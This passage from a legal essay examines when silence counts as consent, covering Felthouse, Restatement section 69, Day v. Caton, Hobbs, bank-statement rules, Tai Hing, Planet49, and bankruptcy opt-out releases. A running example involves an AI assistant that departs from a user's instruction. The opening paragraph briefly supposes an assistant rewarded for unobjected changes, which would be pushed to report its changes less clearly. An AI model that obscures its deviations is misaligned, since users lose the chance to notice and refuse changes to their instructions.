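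Paul was not doing this. He wrote one short letter about one horse, and a prompt answer would have suited him well. The worry grows as messages become cheaper to send and as the sender gains more from the ones that people overlook. (Class actions do bind members who fail to opt out, but a judge supervises the notice they receive.) The worry applies even if nobody means to deceive. A firm that tries several versions of a letter and keeps the one that draws the fewest refusals may end up with the one that people are least likely to read. Something similar could happen to an AI assistant if its developers rewarded it for making changes that users did not object to, since reporting a change clearly would then tend to lower the reward.

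For an AI assistant, the incentive problem probably matters more than the burden of replying, because users can't refuse a change they haven't noticed.

### Meaning yes and saying nothing

None of these arguments fully covers a person who reads that silence will count as acceptance, wants the deal, and stays silent in order to accept. Williston thought there was a good case for finding a contract here, although no court had formally said so.

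Williston's argument starts from offers that people accept by *not* doing something. For example, an aunt promises her nephew £100 if he leaves his drums alone until her exams are over, and he accepts by not playing them. Williston argued that silence could be an acceptance in the same way, provided that the offeror had asked for it and the silent person meant it as acceptance.

The first *Restatement* adopted this view and illustrated it with another horse sale. A offers B, for $250, a horse that B already has in his possession, and says that B need not write because silence will count as acceptance. B says nothing. He owes A $250 if he means to accept, but there is no contract if he doesn't, even though an observer could not tell the two cases apart.

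This rule is awkward for a theory that judges people by outward signs. Karl Llewellyn, who led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, called it "almost lewd" in such a system. Braucher, who was in charge of drafting the Second Restatement, reports the remark but kept the rule, which is now section 69(1)(b). It applies where the offeror has stated, or given the other person reason to understand, that silence can show assent, and the other person "in remaining silent and inactive intends to accept the offer". Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Exceptions* (2016) gives the example of a friend whose car is in your garage. She offers it to you for $4,000 and writes that she will assume you have accepted if she doesn't hear from you. If you say nothing and mean to accept, you have bought the car.

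The rule is easier to defend because it treats the two sides differently. The friend chose to do without an answer, so she can't complain that she was left unsure where she stood. You, who made no such choice, are bound only if you meant to accept. Braucher notes that the revised commentary took up another of Llewellyn's points, that courts sometimes hold one party to a proposed bargain when they would not hold the other.

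Under the exception in section 69(1)(b), the building owner in *Prescott v. Jones* would probably have won. According to LexPlug's *Prescott v. Jones*, insurers wrote to him that they would renew his policy unless he told them not to. He decided to accept and said nothing. The insurers did not renew, and the buildings burned down. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire conceded that the insurers might have waived any need for him to tell them that he accepted, but it still required some outward act of acceptance, so he lost. That seems harsh, because the insurers had invited his silence and he had relied on what they wrote. Under the same exception, Paul and John would probably have had a contract with each other too, leaving aside the need for a written note.

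An owner who receives such a letter could cheat by saying nothing, waiting to see whether there is a fire, and only then deciding what his silence had meant. A court has to rely on whatever else he said or did at the time, such as telling his wife that the insurance was taken care of.

American courts word their jury instructions on silence differently. Under New Mexico's instruction, NMOneSource's *Acceptance; when silence is acceptance*, jurors decide whether the silent person intended to accept through silence, as under section 69. Under California's, in the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 310. Contract Formation* (2026), they decide whether *both* sides understood the silence to mean acceptance.

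In Case D of the digest example, the assistant reported the change but did not tell the user that silence would count as agreement. By Williston's account, even a contented user would not have accepted a contract offered in those terms. If the line had instead read "I will keep including preprints unless you object", a user who read it and was pleased would satisfy section 69(1)(b), but a user who skipped it would not. Neither would reply, so the assistant could not tell which user had accepted.

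### Cross-border sales, unordered goods and ticked boxes

The UN sales convention of 1980, which governs many sales between businesses in different countries, provides in Article 18(1) that "Silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance" (text in UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*). The words "in itself" allow silence to count as acceptance when something else gives it that meaning. Trans-Lex, an online collection of principles of international commercial law, has almost the same sentence, followed by exceptions such as a long-standing business relationship. It links those exceptions, not the rule, to the Latin maxim that whoever is silent seems to consent.

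Unordered goods put more pressure on the recipient than a letter does, because they are already in the recipient's house. The first *Restatement* gives the example of a one-volume Shakespeare that arrives with a note asking the recipient to send $6.50 or say he doesn't want it. He owes nothing if he puts the book on a shelf to await collection, but if he gives it to his wife, he has bought it. The older law therefore protected recipients who didn't reply, as long as they didn't treat the goods as their own.

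Legislators later decided that this was not enough. Since 1970, a US federal statute has let people who receive unordered merchandise in the mail treat it as a gift, and has forbidden the sender to bill them for it. Under Britain's Unsolicited Goods and Services Act 1971, recipients at first had to wait up to six months before the goods became theirs. Later regulations removed the wait for consumers, and rules from 2013 added that a consumer who did not respond had not consented to pay. These laws address the incentive problem, since a seller who hopes that people will overlook the parcel risks losing the goods.

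The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter still. Where a company relies on consent to use someone's personal data, the person must give that consent by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under the regulation's preamble, silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this standard in *Planet49* (2019). Planet49, a German company, ran an online prize draw in 2013. The entry page had a pre-ticked box for agreeing to cookies that would track entrants' browsing for advertising. Entrants could untick it and still enter. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent. It said that establishing objectively whether someone who left it ticked had agreed was practically impossible, because that person might not have read the text beside the box or even noticed the box.

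An entrant who read the text, liked the idea and left the box ticked has therefore not consented, although a person who stayed silent intending to accept an offer could have a contract under section 69(1)(b). The stricter rule makes sense for a website because it can't find out what each visitor intended by doing nothing, and it can easily ask them to tick a box.

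## When does staying silent bind a person?

Courts sometimes hold people to their silence, even people who never meant to agree. *Contracts in United States Common Law* (Davis, 2017) reprints in full section 69 of the Second Restatement, which lists when silence can count as accepting an offer. Section 69(1)(b), the rule about the friend's car, applies only if the silent person intends to accept, but paragraphs (a) and (c) apply whatever that person meant. Paragraph (a) covers people who take the benefit of a service when they had a fair chance to refuse it and reason to know that someone expected payment. Paragraph (c) covers people who, "because of previous dealings or otherwise", ought to say so if they don't want what is offered.

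### Taking a benefit

In 1871 John Day built a brick wall between two plots in Boston, with half of it on the vacant neighbouring plot, in which Asa Caton had an interest. Caton later used the wall. Day said Caton had promised to pay half its value when he used it. Caton said they had never talked about the wall, and nobody else had direct knowledge of whether they had.

In *Day v. Caton* (1876), the trial judge told the jurors that they could not infer a promise to pay merely because Caton knew about the wall and used it, but that they could if Day built it expecting Caton to pay and Caton had reason to know this and let him continue. The jury found for Day, and the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the verdict in an opinion by Justice Devens.

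Caton's silence counted against him because he had reason to know Day expected money. A neighbour who watches someone build a wall or plant a hedge for their own purposes owes nothing. Devens gave the example of a landowner who sees a labourer working in his field day after day, knows that the man expects wages, and could easily tell him to stop. A jury may find that the landowner agreed to pay. It might not if he noticed the labourer only once, in passing, or if objecting would have taken much time and trouble.

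Caton could not refuse a finished wall as easily as he could have refused a labourer's next day of work. Once the wall stood, he could hardly build on his plot without using it, so his use of it was weak evidence that he had agreed to pay. His silence while Day was laying the bricks is better evidence, because Caton could easily have objected then, and Day could have stopped or moved the wall onto his own land.

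States differ on how much the silent person must know. Section 69(1)(a) requires only "reason to know" that the other side expects payment, as the jury instruction in *Day* did. New Mexico's instruction, according to NMOneSource, requires the person to have actually known this when taking the benefit, so Caton might have won there if he hadn't realized that Day expected payment.

Whether silently accepting services implies a promise to pay also depends on who provides them. Williston notes that courts do not usually infer such a promise when a near relative does the work, especially one who lives in the same household. For example, a father who lets his daughter paint the kitchen has probably not agreed to pay her.

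### Past dealings

Hobbs sent eelskins to the Massasoit Whip Company, which kept them for some months without responding. The skins were then destroyed, and the company refused to pay. He had sent the company skins in the same way four or five times before, and it had accepted and paid for them each time.

In *Hobbs v. Massasoit Whip Co.* (1893), Holmes held that a jury could treat a company's silence, together with its keeping the skins Hobbs had sent for an unreasonable time, as acceptance. He agreed that a stranger cannot make someone a buyer by sending goods and waiting, but Hobbs "was not a stranger". The evidence suggested that the company had a standing offer to take skins that were over twenty-two inches long and fit for its business, and the jury had found that Hobbs's skins met those conditions. Sending them therefore put the company under a duty to act on them. Holmes added that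 conduct which signals acceptance is acceptance in law, whatever the person was thinking.

That principle restates the objective theory, which doesn't explain the result by itself. A court did not treat John Felthouse's silence as acceptance, although his uncle had told him that he would take it that way. *Hobbs* came out differently because the earlier shipments had established a practice between the parties in which the company kept and paid for good skins, so Hobbs did not have to invent a meaning for the company's silence.

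How far "not a stranger" extends is less clear. In *Wheeler v. Klaholt*, a Massachusetts case from 1901, two firms disagreed about the terms on which one had shipped goods to the other. The seller told the buyer to send payment by return mail or send the goods back at once. More than a month later, the railroad told the seller that the goods had come back. The court applied *Hobbs* because the parties were not strangers and the goods had not been "foisted upon" the buyer, and it let the jury find a sale. Williston thought this went too far. The buyer had to give up the goods if asked, but he could not see why it had to return them promptly or pay for them. He seems right, because these firms had no practice of treating silence as acceptance.

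Other courts have read paragraph (c) more narrowly. In *William F. Klingensmith, Inc. v. District of Columbia* (1977), a District of Columbia Court of Appeals case, a building contractor and an insurer met to discuss what the contractor owed on a subcontract. Three days later the insurer wrote that its "understanding" was that the contractor owed $8,492.10, and asked for comments. The contractor did not reply. The trial judge found that they had reached no agreement at the meeting, but held that the contractor had accepted the letter by staying silent.

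The appeals court reversed. It read the exception to require that either the silent party took a benefit or the other side relied on the silence. The subcontractor had already done its work, so the letter offered the contractor nothing new. The insurer had lost nothing by waiting because it could still sue on the original claims. The letter was also too vague to settle the whole dispute.

The District of Columbia Court of Appeals drew a contrast with a 1972 case, *Brooks Towers*. The builder in that case answered the owner's work orders on a printed form that gave the extra cost and the extra days. The owner's architect consistently approved or rejected the cost but often didn't respond to the days. The builder reasonably relied on this, and the court treated the silence as acceptance of the extra time. This is close to Case E of the digest example, in which the user asks for shorter summaries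 and doesn't mention the preprints. But the form had a section for the days, so the architect could hardly have missed the request, while a user can comment on the length of a digest without having read the line about preprints.

### When the silent party asked for the offer

In March 1917 a travelling salesman for Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet, a Memphis supplier, called at Holloway's country store in Tennessee and took an order that included fifty barrels of meal. Under the order form, the company was not bound until its Memphis office accepted, but Holloway could not cancel. Holloway heard nothing about the order for about sixty days, although the salesman called on him every week. When he asked for delivery in late May, the company told him that it had never accepted the order. By then the prices of everything he had ordered had risen by about half.

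The Tennessee Supreme Court held the company to the sale. In *Cole-McIntyre-Norfleet Co. v. Holloway*, Chief Justice Lansden (1919) reasoned that otherwise a seller could collect orders, keep its customers tied to them, and decide later whether they had turned out profitable. Some of the goods were also perishable. The company could have written to Holloway on any day of the two months it stayed silent, or had its salesman tell him.

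In its petition for a rehearing, which Lansden sets out, the company quoted a legal encyclopedia's statement of the *Felthouse* rule. The reasons for that rule hardly apply here, because the company had sent a salesman to get the order and had not had an unwanted letter forced on it. The terms bound the customer but not the company, which stood to gain by staying silent while prices moved.

The opinion doesn't mention any earlier orders from Holloway, so the case falls under the words "or otherwise" in paragraph (c). The court put the burden of speaking on the party that set up the arrangement. The digest user is in nearly the opposite position, since they never invited the assistant to propose preprints and had told it not to use them.

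### Bank statements

Section 4-406 of the Uniform Commercial Code gives American law a detailed rule about silence for people who ignore their bank statements. The New Mexico Statutes, *Customer's duty to discover and report unauthorized signature or alteration* (2018), print the section with the official comments.

The bank acts first. If it provides a statement, it must return the paid cheques, make them available, or give enough information for the customer to identify each one. A cheque's number, amount and date of payment are enough.

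The customer must then examine the statement or cheques with reasonable promptness for forgeries of their signature and for alterations, such as a changed amount. If they should reasonably have spotted one from what the bank provided, they must promptly tell the bank.

Suppose a lodger forges three cheques on his landlady's account: $500 in January, $700 on February 20 and $900 on March 20. The bank sends the January statement on February 1, but she doesn't open it until April. The code gives her a reasonable time to report the forgery, up to thirty days, so her time runs out by March 3 at the latest. She bears the loss of the $900 because the bank paid that cheque after her time had run out and before it heard from her. The bank bears the loss on the first two cheques unless it can prove that her delay cost it money, for example because the lodger still had the $500 in March and has since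 spent it.

If she proves that the bank was careless in paying the $900 cheque and that its carelessness contributed substantially to the loss, she and the bank share the loss according to how much each contributed. If she proves that the bank did not pay in good faith, these rules do not bar her claim. But one year after the statement, she can no longer raise the forgery against the bank, regardless of how careful either of them was.

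According to the official comments, the thirty-day limit exists because a forger who gets away with one cheque will probably write another, which the customer can prevent by telephoning the bank.

In one New Mexico case, summarized in the notes to the New Mexico Statutes, a company employee who helped with the bookkeeping forged 211 cheques in eighteen months. The bank had given the statements to that employee, though senior officers looked at them afterwards. The company said the bank had also broken a promise not to cash certain cheques unless an officer presented them. The court thought a jury could find the bank careless, so the company's failure to object did not settle the case.

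Banks can shorten the time for reporting errors by agreement. In the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Stowell v. Cloquet Co-op Credit Union* (1997), Stowell had agreed to report errors within twenty days of the *mailing* of each statement. According to LSD.Law's *Stowell v. Cloquet Co-Op Credit Union Law School Study Guide*, a neighbour stole his cheques and statements and forged about $22,000 worth of cheques over ten months. Stowell told the credit union several times that his statements weren't arriving, but the neighbour also stole the duplicates it mailed. The court enforced the twenty-day limit and found no evidence that the credit union had been careless, so Stowell lost the money. The Minnesota State Auditor's *Examine Bank Statements Promptly to Preserve Potential Claims* cites the case as a warning to read account agreements.

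### Tai Hing and the need for clear terms

English law puts much less of this burden on customers. Tai Hing Cotton Mill, a Hong Kong textile company, had accounts at three banks. Leung, an employee who looked after its accounts almost unsupervised, forged the managing director's signature on about 300 cheques between 1972 and 1978 and took HK$5.5 million. The banks sent monthly statements, but nobody except Leung checked them until a new accountant compared them with the company's books.

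*The Customer's Duty of Care to His Banker* (1986) reprints the banks' terms on errors in statements. Under one bank's terms, customers were "desired" to examine every entry and report any error at once. If the bank received no objection within seven days after the customer received the statement, the account was "deemed to have been confirmed".

The Hong Kong Court of Appeal found for the banks. Mr Justice Cons could think of little more futile than a customer throwing his bank statements in the waste-paper basket. He found little more absurd than expecting a bank to insure the honesty of a clerk whom the customer had left in charge. Mr Justice Hunter called such protection free insurance against dishonest employees.

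The Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Hong Kong, reversed this in 1985. Lord Scarman held that customers owe their bank a duty to take care in drawing cheques and a duty to report forgeries they actually know about. The second duty comes from *Greenwood v Martins Bank*, in which a husband knew that his wife was forging his cheques and told the bank only after her death. If a bank wanted customers to check their statements or lose their claims, its terms had to have "brought home" to customers both the duty and the penalty, and none of the three clauses did. Because the company had no duty to check its statements, the banks could not base an estoppel on its silence.

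*The Customer's Duty of Care to His Banker* sides with Cons, mainly because only the customer can control its own staff. That is a good argument for having a duty, but a weaker one for imposing it on customers who have not agreed to it. Cons himself accepted that an average customer would want to think before agreeing to such a duty. Hicks (1986), in *Tai Hing Cotton Mill Limited v. Liu Chong Hing Bank & Ors*, quotes an English judge who said in 1909 that a bank insisting on such a term would soon lose customers. If people would refuse a term once they understood it, a court should hesitate to find it in a clause that they probably did not understand.

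The American rule is easier to accept partly because the code gives the customer time to object and makes a careless bank share the loss. Under the Hong Kong clause, as the bank read it, the customer would have borne the whole loss after seven days.

### Accounts and letters of confirmation

When a supplier sends a customer a statement of what the customer owes, and the customer keeps it for an unreasonably long time without objecting, American courts can treat the balance as agreed. Lawyers call this an *account stated*. English law is more cautious about bank statements. *The Customer's Duty of Care to His Banker* explains that an account the customer has not disputed would at most be evidence that the figures are right.

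In Germany, a merchant who receives a *commercial letter of confirmation*, which records what the two sides supposedly agreed in their negotiations, must object without undue delay. Otherwise the letter's terms generally become the contract, even where they differ from what the two sides said. A sender cannot rely on this rule after knowingly misreporting the negotiations, or if the letter departs so far from the negotiations that no sender could expect the other side to accept it.

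American courts are less willing to give letters this effect, as *Klingensmith* illustrates. In an older New York case, one firm changed some dates on a draft contract, signed it and sent it back. The other firm put it in its safe and said nothing, and the court found no acceptance. Williston thought that decision "open to question".

### What the exceptions have in common

Five conditions recur in these cases: the parties already have some relation, the information reaches the silent person, objecting is easy, there is time to object, and the other side has reason to expect an objection. The table applies these conditions to the main cases and, as a check, to *Felthouse*.

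| Case | Existing relation? | Did the information arrive? | Easy to object in time? | Reason to expect an objection | Did silence bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Day* | Neighbours | Yes | Yes | Day was building at his own expense and expected payment | Yes |
| *Hobbs* | Yes | Yes | Yes | The company had kept and paid for earlier skins | Yes |
| *Cole-McIntyre* | Its salesman sought the order | Yes | Yes | Holloway could not cancel | Yes |
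| *Stowell* | Yes | No, a thief took it | Doubtful | A twenty-day limit in the agreement | Yes |
| *Tai Hing* | Yes | Yes, but the forger handled it | Yes | An unclear clause | No |
| *Klingensmith* | Yes | Yes | Yes | A letter asking for comments | No |
| *Felthouse* | Uncle and nephew | Yes | Yes | The uncle's own announcement | No |

John Felthouse and the whip company both meet the first four conditions, so whether their silence binds them depends on the fifth. That condition is nearly circular, because a duty to speak just means that it is reasonable to expect an objection.

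The cases behind the fifth condition show what kinds of reason can satisfy it. Caton stood to get half a wall, the whip company had a settled practice, and the Memphis supplier had barred Holloway from cancelling his order. None of these reasons was merely the sender's statement that silence would mean yes. Where a sender does rely on such a statement, as the banks did in *Tai Hing*, the other side must have agreed to it beforehand, and in English law the terms must be very clear.

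The relation between the parties matters less than the list suggests. Caton and Day may never have spoken before Day started building, and a close relation can even count against a duty to speak, as it does for the father with the newly painted kitchen. A relation helps when it has given silence a meaning. Even a few shipments of eelskins can do this, though years of family life may not.

*Stowell* is the worst fit for the idea that silence shows consent. Nobody could infer from Stowell's silence that he approved of his neighbour's forgeries, because he had not seen the statements and had said that they were missing. Arguably, he knew something was wrong and could have asked the credit union to show him his account. That is a reason to make him bear the loss, but it doesn't turn his silence into agreement.

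Section 4-406 never treats a customer's silence as agreement. A customer who reports a forgery too late is "precluded from asserting" it against the bank, which is forfeiture. The landlady with the dishonest lodger has still not authorized the $900 cheque. In *Hobbs* and *Day*, by contrast, silence was evidence that a person had agreed to buy something. The bank-statement rule determines who bears a loss, so citing it does not show that a silent user *approved* a change.

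### Who has to speak first

The silent person's duty to object is separate from the acting person's duty to inform. The husband in *Greenwood* had to speak even though the bank had told him nothing, because he knew about the forgeries and the bank did not. Caton likewise had to object, even without a letter from Day, if he could see the wall going up and had reason to know who was meant to pay for it.

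Most bank customers are not in that position. Under section 4-406, according to the official comments in the New Mexico Statutes, a customer has a duty to examine a statement only if the bank first sends or makes available one that meets the code's standard. The section does not itself require banks to provide statements, but if a bank provides none, the customer has no duty to examine one and the one-year limit doesn't start to run.

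The customer is also responsible only for what they should have discovered "based on the statement or items provided". A line reading "various cheques, $2,100" would not let the landlady identify anything, so she would have no duty to find the lodger's forgery in it. The drafters accepted that even a number, an amount and a date would not help customers who keep no records, and they justified this by the cost of providing more. They also imposed no duty to look for forgeries of endorsements, the signatures a payee uses to pass a cheque on. That seems reasonable, because customers know their own signature and may never have seen the payee's.

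It makes sense to ask a bank's customer to check for forgeries because the customer has information that the bank lacks. The bank may be unable to tell a skilful forgery from a real signature, while the customer knows which cheques they wrote. That reason does not carry over well to an AI assistant. In the digest example, the assistant has both the instruction and the list of papers it cited, so it can find the deviation without help. The only relevant thing the user knows that the assistant doesn't is whether they mind.

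## Is silence after clear notice enough?

Some senders go further than a bank does with a monthly statement, by stating what silence will mean and enclosing a form for refusing. American bankruptcy judges disagree about whether someone who receives such a notice and does not reply has consented. Case D of the digest example raises a similar question, since that user had a clear report and said nothing.

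A *third-party release* is a term in a company's bankruptcy plan that ends creditors' claims against people other than the company, such as its directors, owners or lenders. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that, outside asbestos cases, a plan cannot include such a release without the consent of the affected creditors, but it declined to say what counts as consent.

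Those who get a release often pay for it. Members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, had agreed to put $4.325 billion into its plan in exchange for release from all personal liability (Eggmann, 2025, *Failure to Opt Out of Third-Party Releases*). Companies therefore want to collect as many releases as they can, and many use an *opt-out*, which treats every creditor who does not tick a box or return a form as having agreed. The *Purdue* ruling does not forbid these releases if such silence counts as consent.

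### The mushroom farm and the college fund

The US Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware made the most careful argument against treating silence as consent in *In re Smallhold, Inc* (2024). The bankruptcy plan of Smallhold, a speciality mushroom grower, released claims against its lender and its current directors and officers, among others.

Judge Craig Goldblatt had himself approved opt-out releases in 2023, on what he now called a *default* theory. People who ignore court papers can lose by default. If a bankrupt company wants to transfer 20,000 contracts to a buyer, it may list what it owes under each one in a 300-page schedule in small print, and a supplier who disputes its figure must object or be bound by it. Goldblatt did not assume that every supplier reads the notice and finds its entry. He thought "consent" was an imprecise word for this, and that it might be more accurate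 to say the supplier forfeits its objection.

A court can grant by default only what the law would allow if the facts alleged were true. Before *Purdue*, Delaware judges could in rare cases impose a release on unwilling creditors, so a creditor who disliked one had a reason to appear and object. After *Purdue*, no facts would justify imposing one, so Goldblatt concluded that creditors could no longer lose their claims by failing to object.

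That left a *contract* theory, under which creditors must actively show that they agree. Goldblatt gave two examples of why silence isn't enough. In one, a driver hits another car in a parking garage and writes to its owner that she must release her claim for $100 unless she responds within ten days. No court would hold her to that. In the other, a bankruptcy plan provides that every creditor who doesn't tick an opt-out box owes $100 to the college fund of the chief executive's children.

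The garage letter is much like Paul Felthouse's letter about the horse. The college fund is the better example, because the demand comes in official papers, with a warning and a box to tick, yet no judge would enforce it. Goldblatt complained that the judges who accept opt-outs had named no principle that would allow the release but rule out the college fund.

He also drew on *Chassix*, a 2015 decision in which Judge Wiles pointed out that creditors may assume a package about a company's bankruptcy concerns only their dealings with that company. It is fair to expect a supplier to watch what happens to its unpaid invoices, but less fair to expect it to check the same package for the loss of a claim against somebody who isn't bankrupt. A notice can therefore be clear to anyone who reads it and still be somewhere nobody would think to look.

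Judge Denise Cote reached a similar result with a shorter argument in December 2025, when she struck the releases from the plan of the Brazilian airline GOL. "Outside of rare exceptions, consent cannot be implied from silence", she wrote, in a passage quoted by the law firm Dechert. According to the bankruptcy blog Restructuring GlobalView, GOL had conceded that its creditors had no duty to respond to the opt-out notice. That concession left GOL little chance of winning under ordinary contract law.

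GOL argued that failing to respond can have consequences even for people who have no duty to respond. That is true, but those consequences are a forfeiture, and *Purdue* requires consent. GOL also argued that its creditors had accepted the bankruptcy court's authority. Cote answered that accepting the court's authority did not mean agreeing to any release it might approve.

### Letting somebody else look after it

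Judges who accept opt-outs rely on class-action cases, in which one person sues on behalf of many. In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), people who were owed royalties on natural gas sued Phillips in Kansas for interest on late payments. Most lived in other states, and the average claim was about $100. They received a letter by first-class mail, and anyone who did not mail back a request to be left out would be bound by the result. Phillips argued that the Constitution required people to opt *in*.

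The US Supreme Court disagreed. It said an absent class member may "sit back and allow the litigation to run its course" because the law protects absent members. A judge checks that the person bringing the suit represents the others adequately, and must approve any settlement.

In *Epstein v. Container Store* (February 2026), Judge Lee Rosenthal of the federal district court in Houston applied this reasoning to bankruptcy. The Container Store, a retail chain, had sent a form to creditors who could not vote, stating in bold type that they would "automatically" be deemed to consent unless they opted out. Jones Day's *Southern District of Texas Clarifies Post-Purdue Course for Consensual Third-Party Releases* (2026) explains that Rosenthal thought bankruptcy protects absent creditors at least as well as a class action does, since a committee may represent the unsecured creditors, a government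 official, the US trustee, monitors the case, and no plan takes effect without a judge's approval.

She did not hold that every opt-out establishes consent. In her view, judges should consider whether the form is easy to use and separate from the vote on the plan, whether creditors have used it, and whether the parties discussed the opt-out throughout the case. They should also consider whether the payout is fair, whether the plan has substantial support, whether it would fail if enough creditors opted out, and whether creditors have a special reason to prefer agreeing by silence. In general, she wrote, a court can infer consent because creditors know that the reorganization, and the releases needed to get it, are in their financial interest.

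She therefore refused to bind the shareholders and subordinated claimholders, who were to receive nothing. The plan gave them no vote and no reason to want it to succeed. Adams and Reese's *Silence Is Consent* (2026) quotes her as finding "no basis" to think people who had lost their shares also meant to give up their claims by staying silent.

This seems to supply the principle Goldblatt was looking for. A creditor has no financial interest in the education of the chief executive's children. Two months later, in the Florida case *In re Pat McGrath Cosmetics LLC*, Judge Laurel Isicoff (2026) approved an opt-out for a make-up company's creditors. She considered whether the release related to the creditor's position as a possible claimant and whether it benefited the creditors at all, and said that the college-fund plan would fail this test.

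The principle separates good proposals from bad ones, but it is much less clear that it separates people who agreed from people who didn't. In *Container Store*, a creditor due to be paid in full and a shareholder due to get nothing both received an opt-out form. Under Rosenthal's findings, if neither replied, the creditor consented and the shareholder did not. The difference between them was what they stood to gain, which is a reason to predict that the creditor would have said yes. In *URE*, the English court did not treat such a prediction as approval.

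Rosenthal could reply that people always infer intentions from incentives, and that a prediction is evidence of what the silent person meant. That is partly right. According to the law firm Cadwalader, she held in *In re The Container Store Group* (2026) that silence can be acceptance when the person making the offer has given the other side reason to understand that it may be. This closely resembles section 69(1)(b) of the Second Restatement, but leaves out its requirement that the silent person *intend* to accept. Incentives are evidence of that intention only for creditors who knew there was something to accept. If a creditor never opened the envelope, incentives show at most what the creditor would have wanted.

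Class actions don't fill this gap either. Benjamin Kaplan was the official reporter for the committee that rewrote the federal class-action rule in 1966, and Isicoff quotes his explanation of why people should have to opt out. If they had to ask to be included, he wrote, the rule would freeze out "small claims held by small people", who through ignorance, timidity or unfamiliarity with legal matters would never take the step. Kaplan wanted to include these people because he thought the lawsuit was good for them and they should not lose their share by doing nothing, not because he took their silence as agreement. Under a release, by contrast, a creditor who does nothing loses a claim, although the plan may pay creditors more as a result.

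A class member also has a representative whom a judge has found fit to act for the class. That representative has looked at the case and made decisions, so a silent member is leaving the matter to them. Cote rejected the comparison because GOL's creditors had not had the protections of the class-action rule. Goldblatt was more open to it and said he might decide differently if a bankruptcy plan included those protections. Cooley's *Opting Out of the Opt Out* (2025) describes a judge who did something like this, approving opt-out procedures to the extent that the creditors' committee, as "de facto class representative", approved them. This is probably the strongest version of the argument for opt-outs, but it relies on the committee's decision and hardly at all on what anyone's silence meant.

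Rosenthal answered *Smallhold* partly by pointing out that Texas judges had refused to impose releases on unwilling creditors long before *Purdue*, but had still approved opt-outs. In her view, *Purdue* therefore changed nothing there, and Goldblatt had conceded in a footnote that a Texas judge could fairly say so. But if Goldblatt is right about defaults, the age of the Texas practice doesn't justify it, because judges there had for years been treating silent creditors as bound by releases that no judge could have ordered.

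### Returning the ballot and leaving the box blank

Goldblatt upheld some of the releases in *Smallhold*. The company's ordinary unsecured creditors received a ballot with a box for opting out, and the plan bound only those who returned the ballot without ticking the box. He reasoned that these creditors had not been silent, because they had voted after a warning about what a vote would mean. He compared them to shoppers who click a button to accept a website's terms. The releases failed for shareholders and for creditors due to be paid in full, who had received a notice but no ballot.

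Azul, another Brazilian airline, also used opt-out releases. According to the law firm Benesch, Azul changed its plan so that the releases bound only creditors who returned a ballot without opting out, and argued that leaving the opt-out box blank was an active choice. Judge Sean Lane approved the releases in January 2026. He relied on that change to distinguish the case from *GOL*, and thought the result would be the same under federal and state law.

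Judges who all claim to be looking for consent have ended up binding different people:

| Decision | Voted yes, left the box blank | Voted no, left the box blank | Never replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Smallhold* | Bound | Bound | Not bound |
| *GOL* | Not bound | Not bound | Not bound |
| *Azul* | Bound | Bound | Outside the release |
| *Container Store* | Bound | Bound | Bound, unless due to receive nothing |
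| *Pat McGrath* | Bound | Not bound | Bound, because the class accepted the plan |

Goldblatt and Isicoff disagree most sharply about creditors who voted no. Goldblatt bound them because a vote against the plan shows that the creditor was paying attention. Isicoff thought it unreasonable to read agreement into a refusal, yet she bound creditors who had sent nothing back. Rosenthal sided with Goldblatt on the no voters, reasoning that a vote against the plan may express unhappiness with one's own treatment, while a blank opt-out box signals "an overarching desire for a successful reorganization". A blank box is weak evidence of that desire, particularly when the creditor has just voted against the reorganization.

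In bankruptcy, creditors who don't vote are bound by the vote of their class, and Isicoff treated this as a sign that silence can bind people to a release too. The relevant class in *Pat McGrath*, which had about 350 creditors, accepted the plan only after she let one company file its ballot late. Without that ballot, she wrote, she would have bound only those who voted yes. Whether the silent creditors had "consented" therefore depended on someone else's late ballot. That makes sense as a rule about when a majority may bind a minority, but it is hard to see it as a finding about what the silent creditors meant.

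The middle position does better because it excludes creditors who threw the papers away. A returned ballot shows that somebody opened the envelope and dealt with the form, but not that the voter noticed the opt-out box. In *Chassix*, Wiles called the box, as applied to people who had voted no, "little more than a Court-endorsed trap for the careless or inattentive creditor".

European law would support Wiles's view here, at least for personal data. Planet49's entrants had also acted, by submitting the entry page, but the box they left ticked still did not count as consent. A creditor who votes and ignores a blank opt-out box is in much the same position. Goldblatt would presumably answer that American contract law requires only an act that reasonably looks like agreement after a conspicuous warning, not a separate act for each term.

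His answer depends on the quality of the warning, and the warnings in these cases were not very good. Goldblatt held that Smallhold had "clearly and conspicuously" informed its creditors, but conceded in a footnote that "clear" may be too charitable, since a layperson would not understand the release's legal language. Isicoff found the *Pat McGrath* materials neither hidden nor confusing. Under the ballot's instructions, creditors who voted no had to tick a box to escape the release, but the instruction just above the box was to complete that part only if they were *abstaining*. A careful reader who voted no could have followed that instruction and left the box blank. Isicoff did not bind those creditors, but for a different reason.

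The appeals courts may settle some of this. Petrakov (2026), in *From Purdue to Pat McGrath*, reported in April that GOL's appeal was being briefed at the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, and that a New York bankruptcy judge had certified another case, about the Diocese of Buffalo, for direct appeal to the same court. The Second Circuit does not appear to have decided GOL's appeal by early December 2026. Both sides in *Container Store* have appealed to the Fifth Circuit. For now, according to Bloomberg Law's *Gol Bankruptcy Ruling Narrows Gap Over Liability Shield Consent*, most judges accept opt-outs, and Cote belongs to a growing minority.

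### The boardroom

John Locke argued that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory, or even by travelling on its roads. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons asked what conditions tacit consent must meet to bind people as spoken consent does. He started from a case in which silence is clearly consent. The chairman of a company's board announces that the next meeting will be on a different day from usual and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody speaks. The members have agreed to the change, provided they are all awake and aware of what is going on.

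Simmons set out five conditions for silence to count:

1. The situation clearly calls for people to consent or refuse, and the silent person is aware of this.
2. There is a definite period, of reasonable length, for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
3. The person can tell when that period ends.
4. Objecting is reasonably easy.
5. Objecting would not have extremely harmful consequences for the person.

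A board member's silence is not consent if they are asleep or would lose their livelihood by speaking up. Locke's claim that residents tacitly consent to their government does badly on this test. Nobody asks most residents whether they accept the government, they have no deadline to answer, and the usual way to refuse is to leave the country.

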